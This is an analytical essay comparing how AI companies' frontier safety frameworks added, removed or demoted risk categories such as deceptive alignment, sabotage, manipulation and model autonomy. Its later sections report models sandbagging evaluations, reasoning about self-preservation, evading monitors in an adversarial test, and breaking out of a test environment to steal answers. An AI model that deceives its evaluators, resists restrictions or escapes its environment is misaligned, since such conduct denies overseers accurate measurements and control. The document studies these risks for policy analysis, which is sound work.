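The opposite case is a new category with no threshold or safeguard. The company adds "Mass manipulation", explains that AI could distort public debate, and promises to study the subject. This counts as a change under the reason test because the company has stated a new concern. But the new category doesn't require protective action for any additional models, and the only new duty is to do research. This is some evidence of a new espoused aim but very little evidence that anyone will act on it. A reader should still check for duties elsewhere in the document. For example, OpenAI has no threshold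 for long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, but it plans to respond to this risk by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that reaches High or Critical in a Tracked Category.

In the last example, a company changes only one sentence of its framework. It used to say that it "will stop" training a model that crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards, and it now says that it "will consider whether to continue". Its categories, thresholds and account of the dangers stay the same, so the coverage and reason tests show no change. The duty test does show one, because the company is no longer obliged to stop. Of the five edits, only this one and the unreachable threshold would let the company go ahead with a model it previously had to hold back, and neither alters the list of categories.

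### Where the two distinctions come apart

A company may change a category or a threshold, with or without having questioned its aims. These further invented examples show that all four combinations are possible.

| | Aims not questioned | Aims questioned |
|---|---|---|
| **Category changes** | Researchers develop a reliable test for attacks on water supplies. The risk now meets the company's existing criteria, so the company adds it to the list. | A government uses the company's model to track dissidents. The company decides that it was wrong to count only deaths and financial losses, and adds loss of political freedom. |
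| **Threshold changes** | A trial shows that defenders repair security flaws more slowly than the company assumed. To keep the same margin of safety, it lowers its threshold for cyberattacks. | A cheap attack closes clinics and patients die. The company decides that it should not have measured cyberattacks by their cost, and rewrites the threshold around loss of medical care. |

The examples in the table are easy to classify because each comes with a reason that the reader can trust. Real edits often lack such a reason, and without one a changed threshold could belong in either column. A weakened promise fits neither row, and it is also ambiguous without a trustworthy reason.

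Some edits stay ambiguous even when the company explains them. Suppose a company raises a threshold because its rivals' models already give attackers the same help. The company might believe that its own restraint no longer protects anyone, which is a factual claim that outsiders could test. Or it might now hold itself responsible only for the harm it adds, which is a new view of its obligations. It could believe both, and one sentence in a list of changes would not show which belief led to the edit.

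Timing also makes the two kinds of change hard to tell apart. Argyris and Schön advise looking at where an inquiry goes as well as where it begins. They describe a firm that gives its local units more freedom to win a larger share of its market. As the managers carry out the plan, they discover that it will work only if people can take risks and disagree in public, which the firm had praised but never practised. Similarly, research on a category that a company added only for study could later lead it to reconsider which harms it ought to prevent. The version that introduced the category would not show this, so a reader would have to follow the category through later versions.

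## The risks each version lists, and those that were added

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have together published fifteen versions of their frameworks. The table lists the risk categories in each. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and R&D for research and development.

| Version | Date | Risk categories | List changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | September 2023 | Misuse, chiefly CBRN and cyber; autonomy and replication | First version |
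| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI R&D (cyber operations under assessment, without a threshold) | Yes |
| Anthropic 2.1 | March 2025 | As 2.0 | No (doubtful) |
| Anthropic 2.2 | May 2025 | As 2.0 | No |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage opportunities; automated R&D in key domains | Yes |
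| Anthropic 3.1 | April 2026 | As 3.0 | No |
| Anthropic 3.2 | April 2026 | As 3.0 | No |
| Anthropic 3.3 | May 2026 | As 3.0 | No (doubtful) |
| Anthropic 3.4 | July 2026 | As 3.0, with the sabotage row now called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" | No |
| OpenAI beta | December 2023 | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | First version |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement (Research Categories have no threshold) | Yes |
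| Google DeepMind 1.0 | May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning R&D | First version |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | February 2025 | CBRN; cyber; machine learning R&D; deceptive alignment | Yes |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D; misalignment | Yes |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | As 3.0, with lower thresholds added in some domains | No (doubtful) |

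### Counting the revisions

Of the twelve revisions across the fifteen versions, five changed the list of risks and seven did not. A list counts as changed when a risk gains or loses a threshold, but not when a risk is renamed or gets a second threshold.

Four of the twelve are debatable. In version 2.1, Anthropic added a second threshold for CBRN weapons, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The category stayed the same, but anyone who considers a new type of attacker a new risk would count this as a change of category.

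Anthropic also retitled the sabotage row between April and July 2026 without changing its description. It probably did so in version 3.3, whose changelog mentions "minor terminology changes". In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists the recent changes to its policy under five headings, which cover two thresholds and the dates, redactions and review of the reports, but no new risk category.

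Google DeepMind's version 3.1 is harder to classify. The company's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0, and a note added to the page in April 2026 presents the Tracked Capability Levels as a way to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". The note mentions levels "in certain domains" but no new domain. But if a lesser grade of harm is a different kind of risk, the company widened its list.

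Anthropic's version 2.0 could also be classed as rearranging the list of risks rather than adding to it, if a risk counts as listed once the company names it. Version 1.0 had already mentioned every risk that Anthropic went on to monitor under 2.0, although some appeared only as guesses about the future.

| Company | Revisions | Changed the list | Range if doubtful cases go the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
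| Anthropic | 8 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 4 to 8 |

The claim that most revisions leave the risk categories alone depends a good deal on how often Anthropic publishes, because Anthropic made two thirds of the revisions. It changed its list in two revisions out of eight, while the other two companies together changed theirs in three out of four. Half of Anthropic's revisions came within about three months in 2026, and they dealt with the wording of thresholds, outside review and the handling of Risk Reports. Without those four, five of the remaining eight revisions changed a list. If Anthropic had released those four together, the total would be five out of nine.

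Since the first versions of their frameworks, Anthropic has changed its list of risks about once every nineteen months and Google DeepMind about once every fifteen. OpenAI has changed its list once in three years, though the rewrite that Constantin reported in August may change it again.

All five revisions that changed a list of risks have a new whole version number, and none of the other seven does. The companies choose the numbers, so this partly reflects how they label revisions, but it also suggests that they consider a change of category major and a change of threshold minor enough for a point release.

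OpenAI's one revision mostly removed risks from the list. Its new heading, AI Self-improvement, came from the beta's model autonomy category, which already covered models that can do AI research. That leaves four substantial additions, two by Anthropic and two by Google DeepMind.

### AI research and development at Anthropic

In version 2.0, Anthropic set a threshold for models that could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in a model's training, counting better algorithms as well as more computing power.

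In the changelog for this version, Anthropic explains that a model that speeds up AI research could bring rapid, unpredictable advances and outpace the company's ability to evaluate the new risks. It adds that the same ability may be an early warning that AI will soon automate research in other fields. The category therefore differs in kind from CBRN weapons, because faster AI research doesn't itself kill anyone but would make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

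Anthropic only partly specified what it would do if a model reached the threshold. It required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects a model's weights from most thieves other than states. It expected to need stronger security, especially if research accelerated dramatically, and to require a strong argument about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. It did not require the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which guards against misuse by customers, although it did for CBRN weapons.

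Anthropic postponed the details until a model reached a "checkpoint", the ability to carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. A model below the checkpoint could not have reached the full threshold. Once a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would specify the safeguards fully and review its whole list of thresholds.

Anthropic had already raised this danger in version 1.0, which lists "Autonomous AI research" among its early guesses about ASL-4, the level after the one the company was then preparing for. The concern there was that someone could steal a model whose weights would give "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". Version 2.0 covers a broader problem, since an honest developer could also cause the harm by using its own model to speed up its work. Google DeepMind had listed machine learning R&D five months before version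 2.0, and OpenAI's beta had covered it before that.

So Anthropic moved an old danger into the list and gave a broader account of how it leads to harm. It had announced in advance, under what it called iterative commitments, that it would define each new safety level before training models that needed it. An addition made on such a schedule fits single-loop learning well, because the company still wanted to prevent catastrophes but changed its view of where one might start.

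Anthropic's February 2026 revision of the category looks more like a change of aim. Version 3.0 widened the category from AI research to research in any "key domain" where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly upset the global balance of power. Its examples are AI, energy, robotics and weapons development. It also recommends that developers restrict what malicious insiders, including a company's own chief executive, can do with such models.

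In version 1.0, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, "directly caused by an AI model". It excluded broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part from the document's scope, though it called them important. A country gaining a sudden military lead because AI redesigned its weapons is a fairly clear case of such a process, and version 3.0's list covers it.

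The wider category may be less of a change than it seems. Anthropic's evaluations still cover only AI research, which it considers easier to assess, so the category has little practical effect for now. The company's 2024 remark about research in other fields also shows that it had been considering the idea for some time. But better tests and more capable models would not be enough to explain a concern with who holds power, which is different from a concern with how many people die.

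### Deceptive alignment and misalignment at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's first framework covered things a model might do or help someone do, such as making a pathogen or running copies of itself on rented computers. Version 2.0, released in February 2025, added deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers wish while they are watching but hides other aims.

Nobody can read a model's aims directly, so Google DeepMind based its thresholds on instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal, which a model would need in order to deceive. A model reaches the first level when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can no longer rule out its seriously undermining human control. The proposed response was an automated monitor that checks the reasoning the model writes down before it answers. The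 second level covers models that could undermine control despite such a monitor. The company had no settled safeguard for that level and treated finding one as a research problem.

Seven months later, Google DeepMind extended this approach in version 3.0. Flynn and colleagues describe the earlier levels as exploratory, and say the framework now addresses future cases in which misaligned models might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". Their reasoning starts from the existing thresholds for machine learning R&D, where the company had treated a model that can accelerate AI research as dangerous mainly because someone might misuse it. But such a model might also act without direction, and AI companies are likely to build it into the process they use to develop and release other models.

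The new protocol relies on safety case reviews, which are detailed analyses meant to show that the company has reduced a risk to a manageable level. Google DeepMind already did these reviews before releasing a model to the public. It now extends them to large-scale internal use for the advanced machine learning R&D thresholds.

This change is bigger than it looks from the list of headings. The company may now have to review a model that no customer ever uses, so the framework's coverage has changed. The company also has a new duty and a new reason for concern about an ability it was already tracking.

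Anthropic had already warned in version 1.0, in September 2023, that a misaligned model at ASL-4 might be aware enough to conceal its abilities during some tests, which would make the tests hard to design. Google DeepMind's first version had an autonomy category, which the company dropped when it added deceptive alignment. Arguably, it was still worried about models escaping human control but had changed its mind about how that would happen. A model that deceives its overseers can do harm without first getting out of the company, as it would have to do to copy itself onto rented computers.

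On that reading, the addition corrects an assumption without changing the aim. Flynn and colleagues support this reading by attributing the whole revision to lessons from earlier versions, collaboration with experts and evolving good practice. They do not describe any event that showed the old list was wrong, and they treat misalignment as a potential future problem.

### Harmful manipulation at Google DeepMind

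The other addition in September 2025 is much more clearly new, since nothing in Google DeepMind's earlier versions resembles it. The threshold covers models with manipulative abilities powerful enough to be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes ...". It applies only if the change happens over the course of people's interactions with the model and could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale.

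This definition refers to misuse, so it does not obviously cover a model that manipulates people without anyone directing it to. It also requires the manipulation to happen in conversation with the model, so a propagandist who uses AI to mass-produce leaflets would probably fall outside it. The definition does not specify the "identified high stakes contexts", which leaves Google DeepMind to identify them. Elections and bank runs would be natural candidates.

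Flynn and colleagues explain the addition by saying that it "builds on and operationalizes" the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people, and they promise further work on measuring the risk. They don't suggest that manipulation has become more dangerous or that the company was wrong to omit it before. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI had named the same risk two months earlier. Under the general rule for Critical Capability Levels, the company reviews a safety case before publicly releasing a model that reaches the threshold.

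Other companies had already considered the risk of manipulation when Google DeepMind added it to its list in September 2025. OpenAI included persuasion in the beta version of its framework in December 2023, but removed it in April 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models in a footnote to version 2.0 of its framework in October 2024, but considered the ability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments.

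The three companies reached different answers from much the same technology and research, which suggests that the evidence did not settle the matter and that each company's view of its own job played a part. However, Anthropic's footnote and Google DeepMind's announcement suggest a rule like OpenAI's, under which a risk must be measurable before it is listed. If Google DeepMind followed such a rule, it added manipulation because its tests had improved, which would be single-loop learning.

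The best available evidence on why Google DeepMind added manipulation is the reason it gave, which suggests that its ability to measure the risk had changed. The addition could also reflect a change in what the company considers a severe harm. The other misuse categories involve weapons or attacks on computers, whereas manipulation works through what people believe and choose, so a company that calls it a severe harm must have some view about when influence becomes an injury. Google DeepMind may have held that view all along and lacked only the tests. Its announcement doesn't indicate whether it did.

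### Misaligned systems at Anthropic

Five months after Google DeepMind extended its approach to misalignment, Anthropic gave the subject its own row in version 3.0, called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". The row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. A system reaches the threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

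For the near future, Anthropic has AI companies in mind, presumably including itself. A model widely used at one of these companies might manipulate how its successors are trained, or tamper with the evidence about whether they are safe. The row might later apply to systems in government.

The column that lists these thresholds is headed "Capability or usage threshold". Whether a model reaches a threshold now depends on what people let it do as well as on what it can do, which was the only test in Anthropic's earlier versions. The same model might be below the threshold while a few engineers use it to draft code, and above it once the company lets it run training jobs and review its own successors' test results.

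As in the row on existing chemical and biological weapons, one column gives Anthropic's own plan and the other gives its recommendation for every frontier developer. Anthropic plans to use its Risk Reports to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It recommends that each developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first this argument can be simple and rest mainly on what the models cannot do. As that argument becomes harder to maintain, a developer would probably need some mixture of restricted access, code review, internal monitoring and evidence that its models are not inclined to deceive.

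Of the four additions, this one has the longest history in Anthropic's own documents. In version 1.0, Anthropic named "autonomy and replication" as one of two general sources of catastrophic risk and explained that autonomous systems might act against their designers' intent even if nobody meant to misuse them. In version 2.0, it said the framework might have to cover other risks in future, such as an AI system trying to subvert its operators' goals. By version 2.1, Anthropic required an "affirmative case" about misaligned goals for any model that could replace an entry-level researcher. The case had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

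The affirmative case depended on Anthropic knowing when a model had reached that point, which proved difficult. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Because of this difficulty, Anthropic had already promised, when it launched the previous model, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report on Opus 4.6 the same day as the announcement. Version 3.0, which added a row on sabotage, came out two weeks later.

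Of the four additions, this one comes closest to what Argyris and Schön would call the correction of an error. Anthropic had expected to be able to tell whether a model was below the threshold, and found that it often could not. It changed its practice first, then updated its policy to match. No document quoted here states that the difficulty with Opus 4.6 and its predecessor led to the new row, though the timing makes some connection likely.

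Even so, the lesson was about how to watch for the danger. Anthropic already believed that misaligned models could do catastrophic harm and wanted to prevent it. It gave up the idea that it could leave the question until a model was able to replace a researcher. The new row covers more because it applies earlier, to models with only "moderate" abilities. The duty is softer in one respect, because the old affirmative case had to show that the risk was acceptable, while Anthropic's own plan now is to describe the level of risk and the standard it expects to meet.

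The later title, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", fits this history because it names the cause of the danger, whereas the old title named the opportunity. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic devotes more than sixty pages to the subject and labels it the first of its "autonomy" threat models, which recalls the category in version 1.0. Although the row may have been new in February 2026, the company had been working towards it for more than two years.

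### Other companies and less visible changes

Among the other companies, Meta made the clearest change. Its first framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its replacement, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026, also covers loss of control. Within about fourteen months, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta each listed misaligned or uncontrolled models as a separate risk.

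xAI, the developer of Grok, published a draft in February 2025 and a finished framework in August of that year. It organised both around malicious use and loss of control, so it changed a good deal of detail without changing its main categories. Companies that started late could also include from the outset what others had needed to add. Amazon's framework of February 2025 listed automated AI R&D beside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and Microsoft's, from the same month, listed advanced autonomy.

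Comparing versions of a framework depends on what the company keeps on its website. Google DeepMind lists all four of its versions with their dates. Anthropic also keeps its old versions online, and it provides a "redline", a copy with every changed word marked, for version 2.2 and the four point releases of 2026. It provides none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two that changed the list of risks. A redline of a complete rewrite would probably be unreadable, but without one readers have to find the largest changes by hand.

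Anthropic can now also add to the risks it assesses without revising its framework. Under version 3.1, Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess, and must assess "at a minimum" those in the framework. For example, it could add cyberattacks to its next Risk Report without changing the framework's four rows.

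## Risks removed, demoted or set aside

In April 2025 OpenAI narrowed the list of risks tracked under its safety framework. It dropped persuasion altogether, reclassified nuclear and radiological weapons as a risk to research, and kept thresholds for only one part of what it had called model autonomy. The revised framework also lists five criteria that a risk must meet to become a Tracked Category, which has thresholds and safeguards.

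The five criteria in version 2 shifted the burden of proof onto the case for including a risk. In the beta version, OpenAI looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and it admitted that its thresholds were speculative. It included a risk if omitting it would have left a gap in that set. Under version 2, OpenAI lists a risk only if it meets all five criteria, even if omitting it leaves a large gap.

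### Persuasion and the five criteria

In the beta, persuasion meant using model-generated text or conversation to convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. A model counted as Medium if its output was as persuasive as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, as High if it matched a "country-wide change agent", and as Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI could not release a model that still scored High after safeguards.

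In version 2, OpenAI says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but not which criteria they fail. Persuasion meets two of the five fairly easily. One requires a plausible causal path to severe harm, and the beta had sketched most of one, in which a very persuasive model becomes a weapon for controlling nation-states. Mass death would take another step, such as a war that a deceived public supports, but wars have started that way without AI. The other requires the risk to be net new, and OpenAI lets a familiar outcome qualify if AI makes it possible on a new scale, for a new kind of actor or at a new cost. Propaganda is ancient, but AI could make it affordable to hold a skilled private conversation with every voter.

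Measurability is more doubtful, because a test has to track the potential for severe harm closely. Researchers can measure how far a chatbot changes people's minds. Fortune (2025) mentioned work at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. But such a result is weak evidence of how chatbots would affect an election, where both sides have them and voters talk to one another.

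The harm from an influence campaign is also not clearly "instantaneous or irremediable", since a campaign usually takes weeks and its opponents can answer it. Persuaded people may not want a remedy, but this objection is weaker for a model at the beta's High level than for one at Critical, where it is strong, because most countries have gifted campaigners on more than one side.

Persuasion fails most clearly on severity. A stolen election doesn't by itself kill anyone, and it need not do economic damage on the scale that OpenAI counts as severe. OpenAI's explanation points to this criterion, since OpenAI stresses that the framework covers only "a specific definition of severe harms". But OpenAI had already set nearly the same bar for catastrophic risk in a footnote to the beta, at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the death or severe harm of many people. It still listed persuasion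 then, because a High model could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". OpenAI therefore kept nearly the same definition of harm but applied it more strictly.

### Where OpenAI put persuasion instead

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to the company's other policies. These include restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations into misuse such as influence operations, and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI also supports an industry standard for marking where content came from, and bills on the same subject in Florida and California. None of these measures depends on how persuasive a model is, whereas under the beta framework a jump in persuasive ability could have delayed a release.

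OpenAI defends the move by arguing that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The argument has some merit. An influence operation often shows up as a pattern across many accounts, which a company can see only after release, and a model that can write a persuasive lie can also write a persuasive correction, as the work on conspiracy theories suggests. But both points also apply to cyberattacks. OpenAI monitors accounts for signs of hacking and knows that defenders need the same skills as attackers, yet it still tests every major model for cyber ability before release. OpenAI's argument therefore supports monitoring but doesn't justify ending the tests, and the case for removal depends on severity.

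Some Members of the European Parliament were worried at the time about a similar change in the European Union's code of practice. Fortune reported that a draft had downgraded tests for disinformation and harm to democracy from mandatory to voluntary. The final code did name harmful manipulation. In May 2026 OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting Californian and European rules, which lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control.

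Persuasion has only partly returned. OpenAI sets three capability tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The governance framework also has a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework still omits persuasion, and OpenAI said when it announced the governance framework that the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

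### The parts of model autonomy

OpenAI split two of the beta's categories and scattered the pieces.

| In the beta, December 2023 | In version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Model autonomy: doing AI research | Tracked Category (AI Self-improvement) |
| Model autonomy: surviving and copying itself | Research Category (Autonomous Replication and Adaptation) |
| Model autonomy: carrying out long chains of actions | Research Category (Long-range Autonomy) |
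| CBRN: biological and chemical | Tracked Category |
| CBRN: nuclear and radiological | Research Category |
| Persuasion: changing beliefs | Outside the framework |
| Persuasion: tests for deception and social engineering | No category of their own; both abilities appear within Research Categories |
| Unknown unknowns | No separate process |

Under the beta, a model would reach the Critical level for autonomy if it could survive and replicate "in the wild" at a profit with minimal instruction, copy itself out of OpenAI's computers past the existing security, or conduct AI research entirely by itself. If a model had any one of these abilities, OpenAI could not have developed it further, except to make it safer, until safeguards had reduced the risk. In version 2, only the research ability has a Critical threshold. OpenAI would no longer have to halt development of a model because it could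 survive and replicate on its own, unless the model also crossed a threshold in another category.

OpenAI says it singled out self-improvement because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities is a distinct danger with its own tests. It did not do the same for the other two because their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". Those threat models are unlikely to have been more mature in 2023, when OpenAI wrote thresholds for both risks anyway, so the change reflects a stricter standard more than a change in what was known.

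"Unknown unknowns", one of the beta's five main elements, was a standing search for dangers nobody had thought of yet, not a risk category. OpenAI wrote that its list of categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made its Preparedness team responsible for looking out for new risks and arguing for their inclusion. The team also had to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. In version 2, OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment" and promises to review its categories periodically or when it learns something significant, but it assigns the search to no particular team and requires no monthly report. None of the twelve entries in the change log mentions the loss of this search, though one covers the demotion of safety drills.

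### What a Research Category lacks

OpenAI measures a Tracked capability for every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. For a Research Category, it promises to develop threat models, work on tests and publish summaries of its findings "where feasible". The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and may recommend changes. OpenAI labels the response it lists for each Research Category a "Potential response".

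A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, concerned which safeguards the company's framework required. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. For such models, the framework's safeguards column includes protections against misalignment when the company uses the model widely in-house. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving these protections out. OpenAI answered that they apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. That phrase appears in the framework, but in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

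OpenAI was uncertain about both abilities but took extra precautions only for cyber, the one with a threshold. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of High cyber ability. The model had passed the marks set on three kinds of test, however, so OpenAI could not rule the ability out and added safeguards. Nolan reports that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It used substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, concluded that the model did not have the ability, and required nothing further. Yet the system card describes results that suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy".

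Five months later two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They reportedly operated on their own for days. The founder of the Midas Project argued that a model able to do this clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). The incident provided evidence of autonomy that OpenAI's tests could not. By September OpenAI was treating autonomy as a reason to act. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the need for safeguards inside the company to Astra's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously".

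Even so, OpenAI has not promoted any of the five Research Categories. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 still reported sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests) and undermining safeguards as Research Categories. In September, OpenAI was still judging Astra by version 2's cyber thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to a promotion, since its tiers for loss of control cover deception, evading monitors and acquiring resources against active countermeasures. But OpenAI calls those tiers exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to better reflect future models, but doesn't say whether the list of categories will change.

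### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI gives two reasons for demoting nuclear weapons. The first is that they are hard to make. A bomb-maker needs fissile material, specialised equipment and expertise that governments keep secret, so help from a chatbot would remove only some of the obstacles. The second is that, according to OpenAI, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Only the first reason suggests that the risk is small, because the second would leave OpenAI unable to tell how large it is.

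The argument about obstacles is also weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI gives them lower priority in its research than nuclear weapons because it expects them to do much less harm. It still doesn't allow its models to help with either kind, and it builds in safeguards against high-risk requests about weapons and tests whether its models refuse them. But it has dropped the threshold, so it no longer has any duty to hold back a model whose abilities in this field become dangerous.

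Anthropic narrowed its CBRN category in a similar way ten months later, though its new headings make the change less obvious. Up to version 2.2, its threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both of the rows that replaced it in version 3.0 cover only chemical and biological weapons. A model that could help a physics graduate build a radiological weapon, but was useless for chemistry and biology, would have needed ASL-3 protections under version 2.2. Under version 3.0 it would fall in neither row.

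The practical effect is probably modest, since a model that is strong in physics is unlikely to be useless in biology, and its biology capabilities will usually trigger ASL-3 protections. But filters that catch questions about pathogens may not catch questions about radioactive sources, so the wording could affect what Anthropic builds. Anthropic can also assess nuclear risk in its Risk Reports. OpenAI's reasons would apply equally to Anthropic, though the rows do not contain a reason. Google DeepMind still includes all four kinds of weapon in its threshold, so secrecy does not force a company to drop two of them.

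### Anthropic's replication checkpoint

Anthropic demoted a risk before OpenAI did. Under version 1.0 of its policy, a model needed ASL-3 protections if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at half of a set of laboratory tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that threshold in version 2.0 with its software engineering checkpoint. A model that reached the checkpoint would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, rather than automatically triggering stronger protections as the old threshold would have.

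Anthropic presented this level of skill as a step towards automated AI research and other abilities that might deserve similar attention, such as autonomous replication. On this view, a model that can do half a day's programming is a warning of several dangers, but that ability alone does not yet make it dangerous enough to need the full protections. Anthropic seems to have concluded that the old threshold measured the wrong thing, or measured it too early. A lack of tests does not explain the change, because the threshold had a list of tasks and a pass mark, which made it one of the easiest to measure in any framework.

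Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy category in February 2025, and OpenAI moved replication to its Research Categories that April. Within about six months, all three companies had stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as a separate threshold. They may have reached the same view separately, but they also read one another's frameworks. OpenAI says that updated frameworks from its peers helped inform version 2, and that Meta's framework helped shape the five criteria.

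### Dangers that nobody can measure

The measurability criterion may exclude the risks that most need attention, because being hard to test for does not make a harm less likely or less severe. The information needed for a test may be secret, as with nuclear weapons. The harm may involve a whole society, which no laboratory can reproduce. Or the ability may interfere with the test, as sandbagging does. People have also had the least time to build tests for unfamiliar dangers. The criterion gives companies little incentive to finish a test, because a good test could turn a subject for research into a reason to delay a product.

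Sandbagging makes the objection stronger, because it threatens the measurements in every other category. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. That result came from an adversarial test and does not show that Astra deliberately underperforms in ordinary evaluations. But if a model did, OpenAI could wrongly judge a Tracked capability to be below the threshold.

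A defender of the criterion can reply that a threshold doesn't constrain a company if nobody can test whether a model has reached it. The beta set its High level for persuasion at a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". Nobody knows how to show whether a model meets that description, so OpenAI could always have decided that its newest model fell short, and no outsider could have proved otherwise. The company could instead have held back every model it was unsure about, but then it might never have released another one. Listing such a risk may also do harm, because readers will assume that somebody is checking for it.

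This reply is right about thresholds, but an unmeasurable risk can still carry a duty if the company ties that duty to something it can observe. OpenAI plans to respond to long-range autonomy with a report on misalignment safeguards. A model's rating in a Tracked Category would trigger the report, so nobody would have to measure autonomy. For sandbagging, OpenAI suggests assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model could really do. Anthropic similarly writes its sabotage reports without first settling whether a model has crossed the threshold for AI research.

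The strength of this reply depends on the risk. For autonomy and sandbagging, a company can monitor its models, restrict access to them and write a safety argument without too great a burden, so the lack of a good test is a poor reason to require nothing. The reply is stronger for persuasion, because nearly every use of a chatbot involves some persuasion, and a precaution strong enough to matter would restrict ordinary conversation. Even then, it supports dropping only the threshold, since OpenAI could have kept testing persuasion as a sixth Research Category and publishing the results.

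### Standing tests and changed aims

OpenAI published its five criteria and the removal of these risks together. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the company wrote the criteria first and found that persuasion did not meet them, or decided to drop persuasion and wrote criteria to exclude it. This makes the removals harder to classify as single-loop learning than if OpenAI had applied criteria it already had. Later promotions or demotions under these criteria will be easier to interpret because the criteria were published beforehand.

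Nuclear and radiological weapons are the clearest case of an unchanged aim. OpenAI still regards a nuclear attack as a severe harm and wants to prevent it, and its reasons for the change concern secrecy and physical obstacles. The demoted parts of model autonomy seem similar, since OpenAI says they could qualify once it understands them better. Anthropic's checkpoint also fits single-loop learning, because the company changed its view of what early autonomy indicates but remained concerned about where autonomy might lead. Its narrower category for weapons could rest on a similar judgment of fact, or on a decision to accept more risk.

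Persuasion is the best candidate for a changed aim. OpenAI once treated damage to democracy as reason enough to hold back a model, and it now handles that risk through its product rules. It still prohibits political manipulation, but it moved this goal out of the policy that can stop a release. In Hall's scheme, reordering goals belongs to the deepest kind of policy change. Double-loop learning also involves reconsidering after something goes against expectations, but OpenAI cites no failed test or surprising result about persuasion, only criteria that persuasion does not meet.

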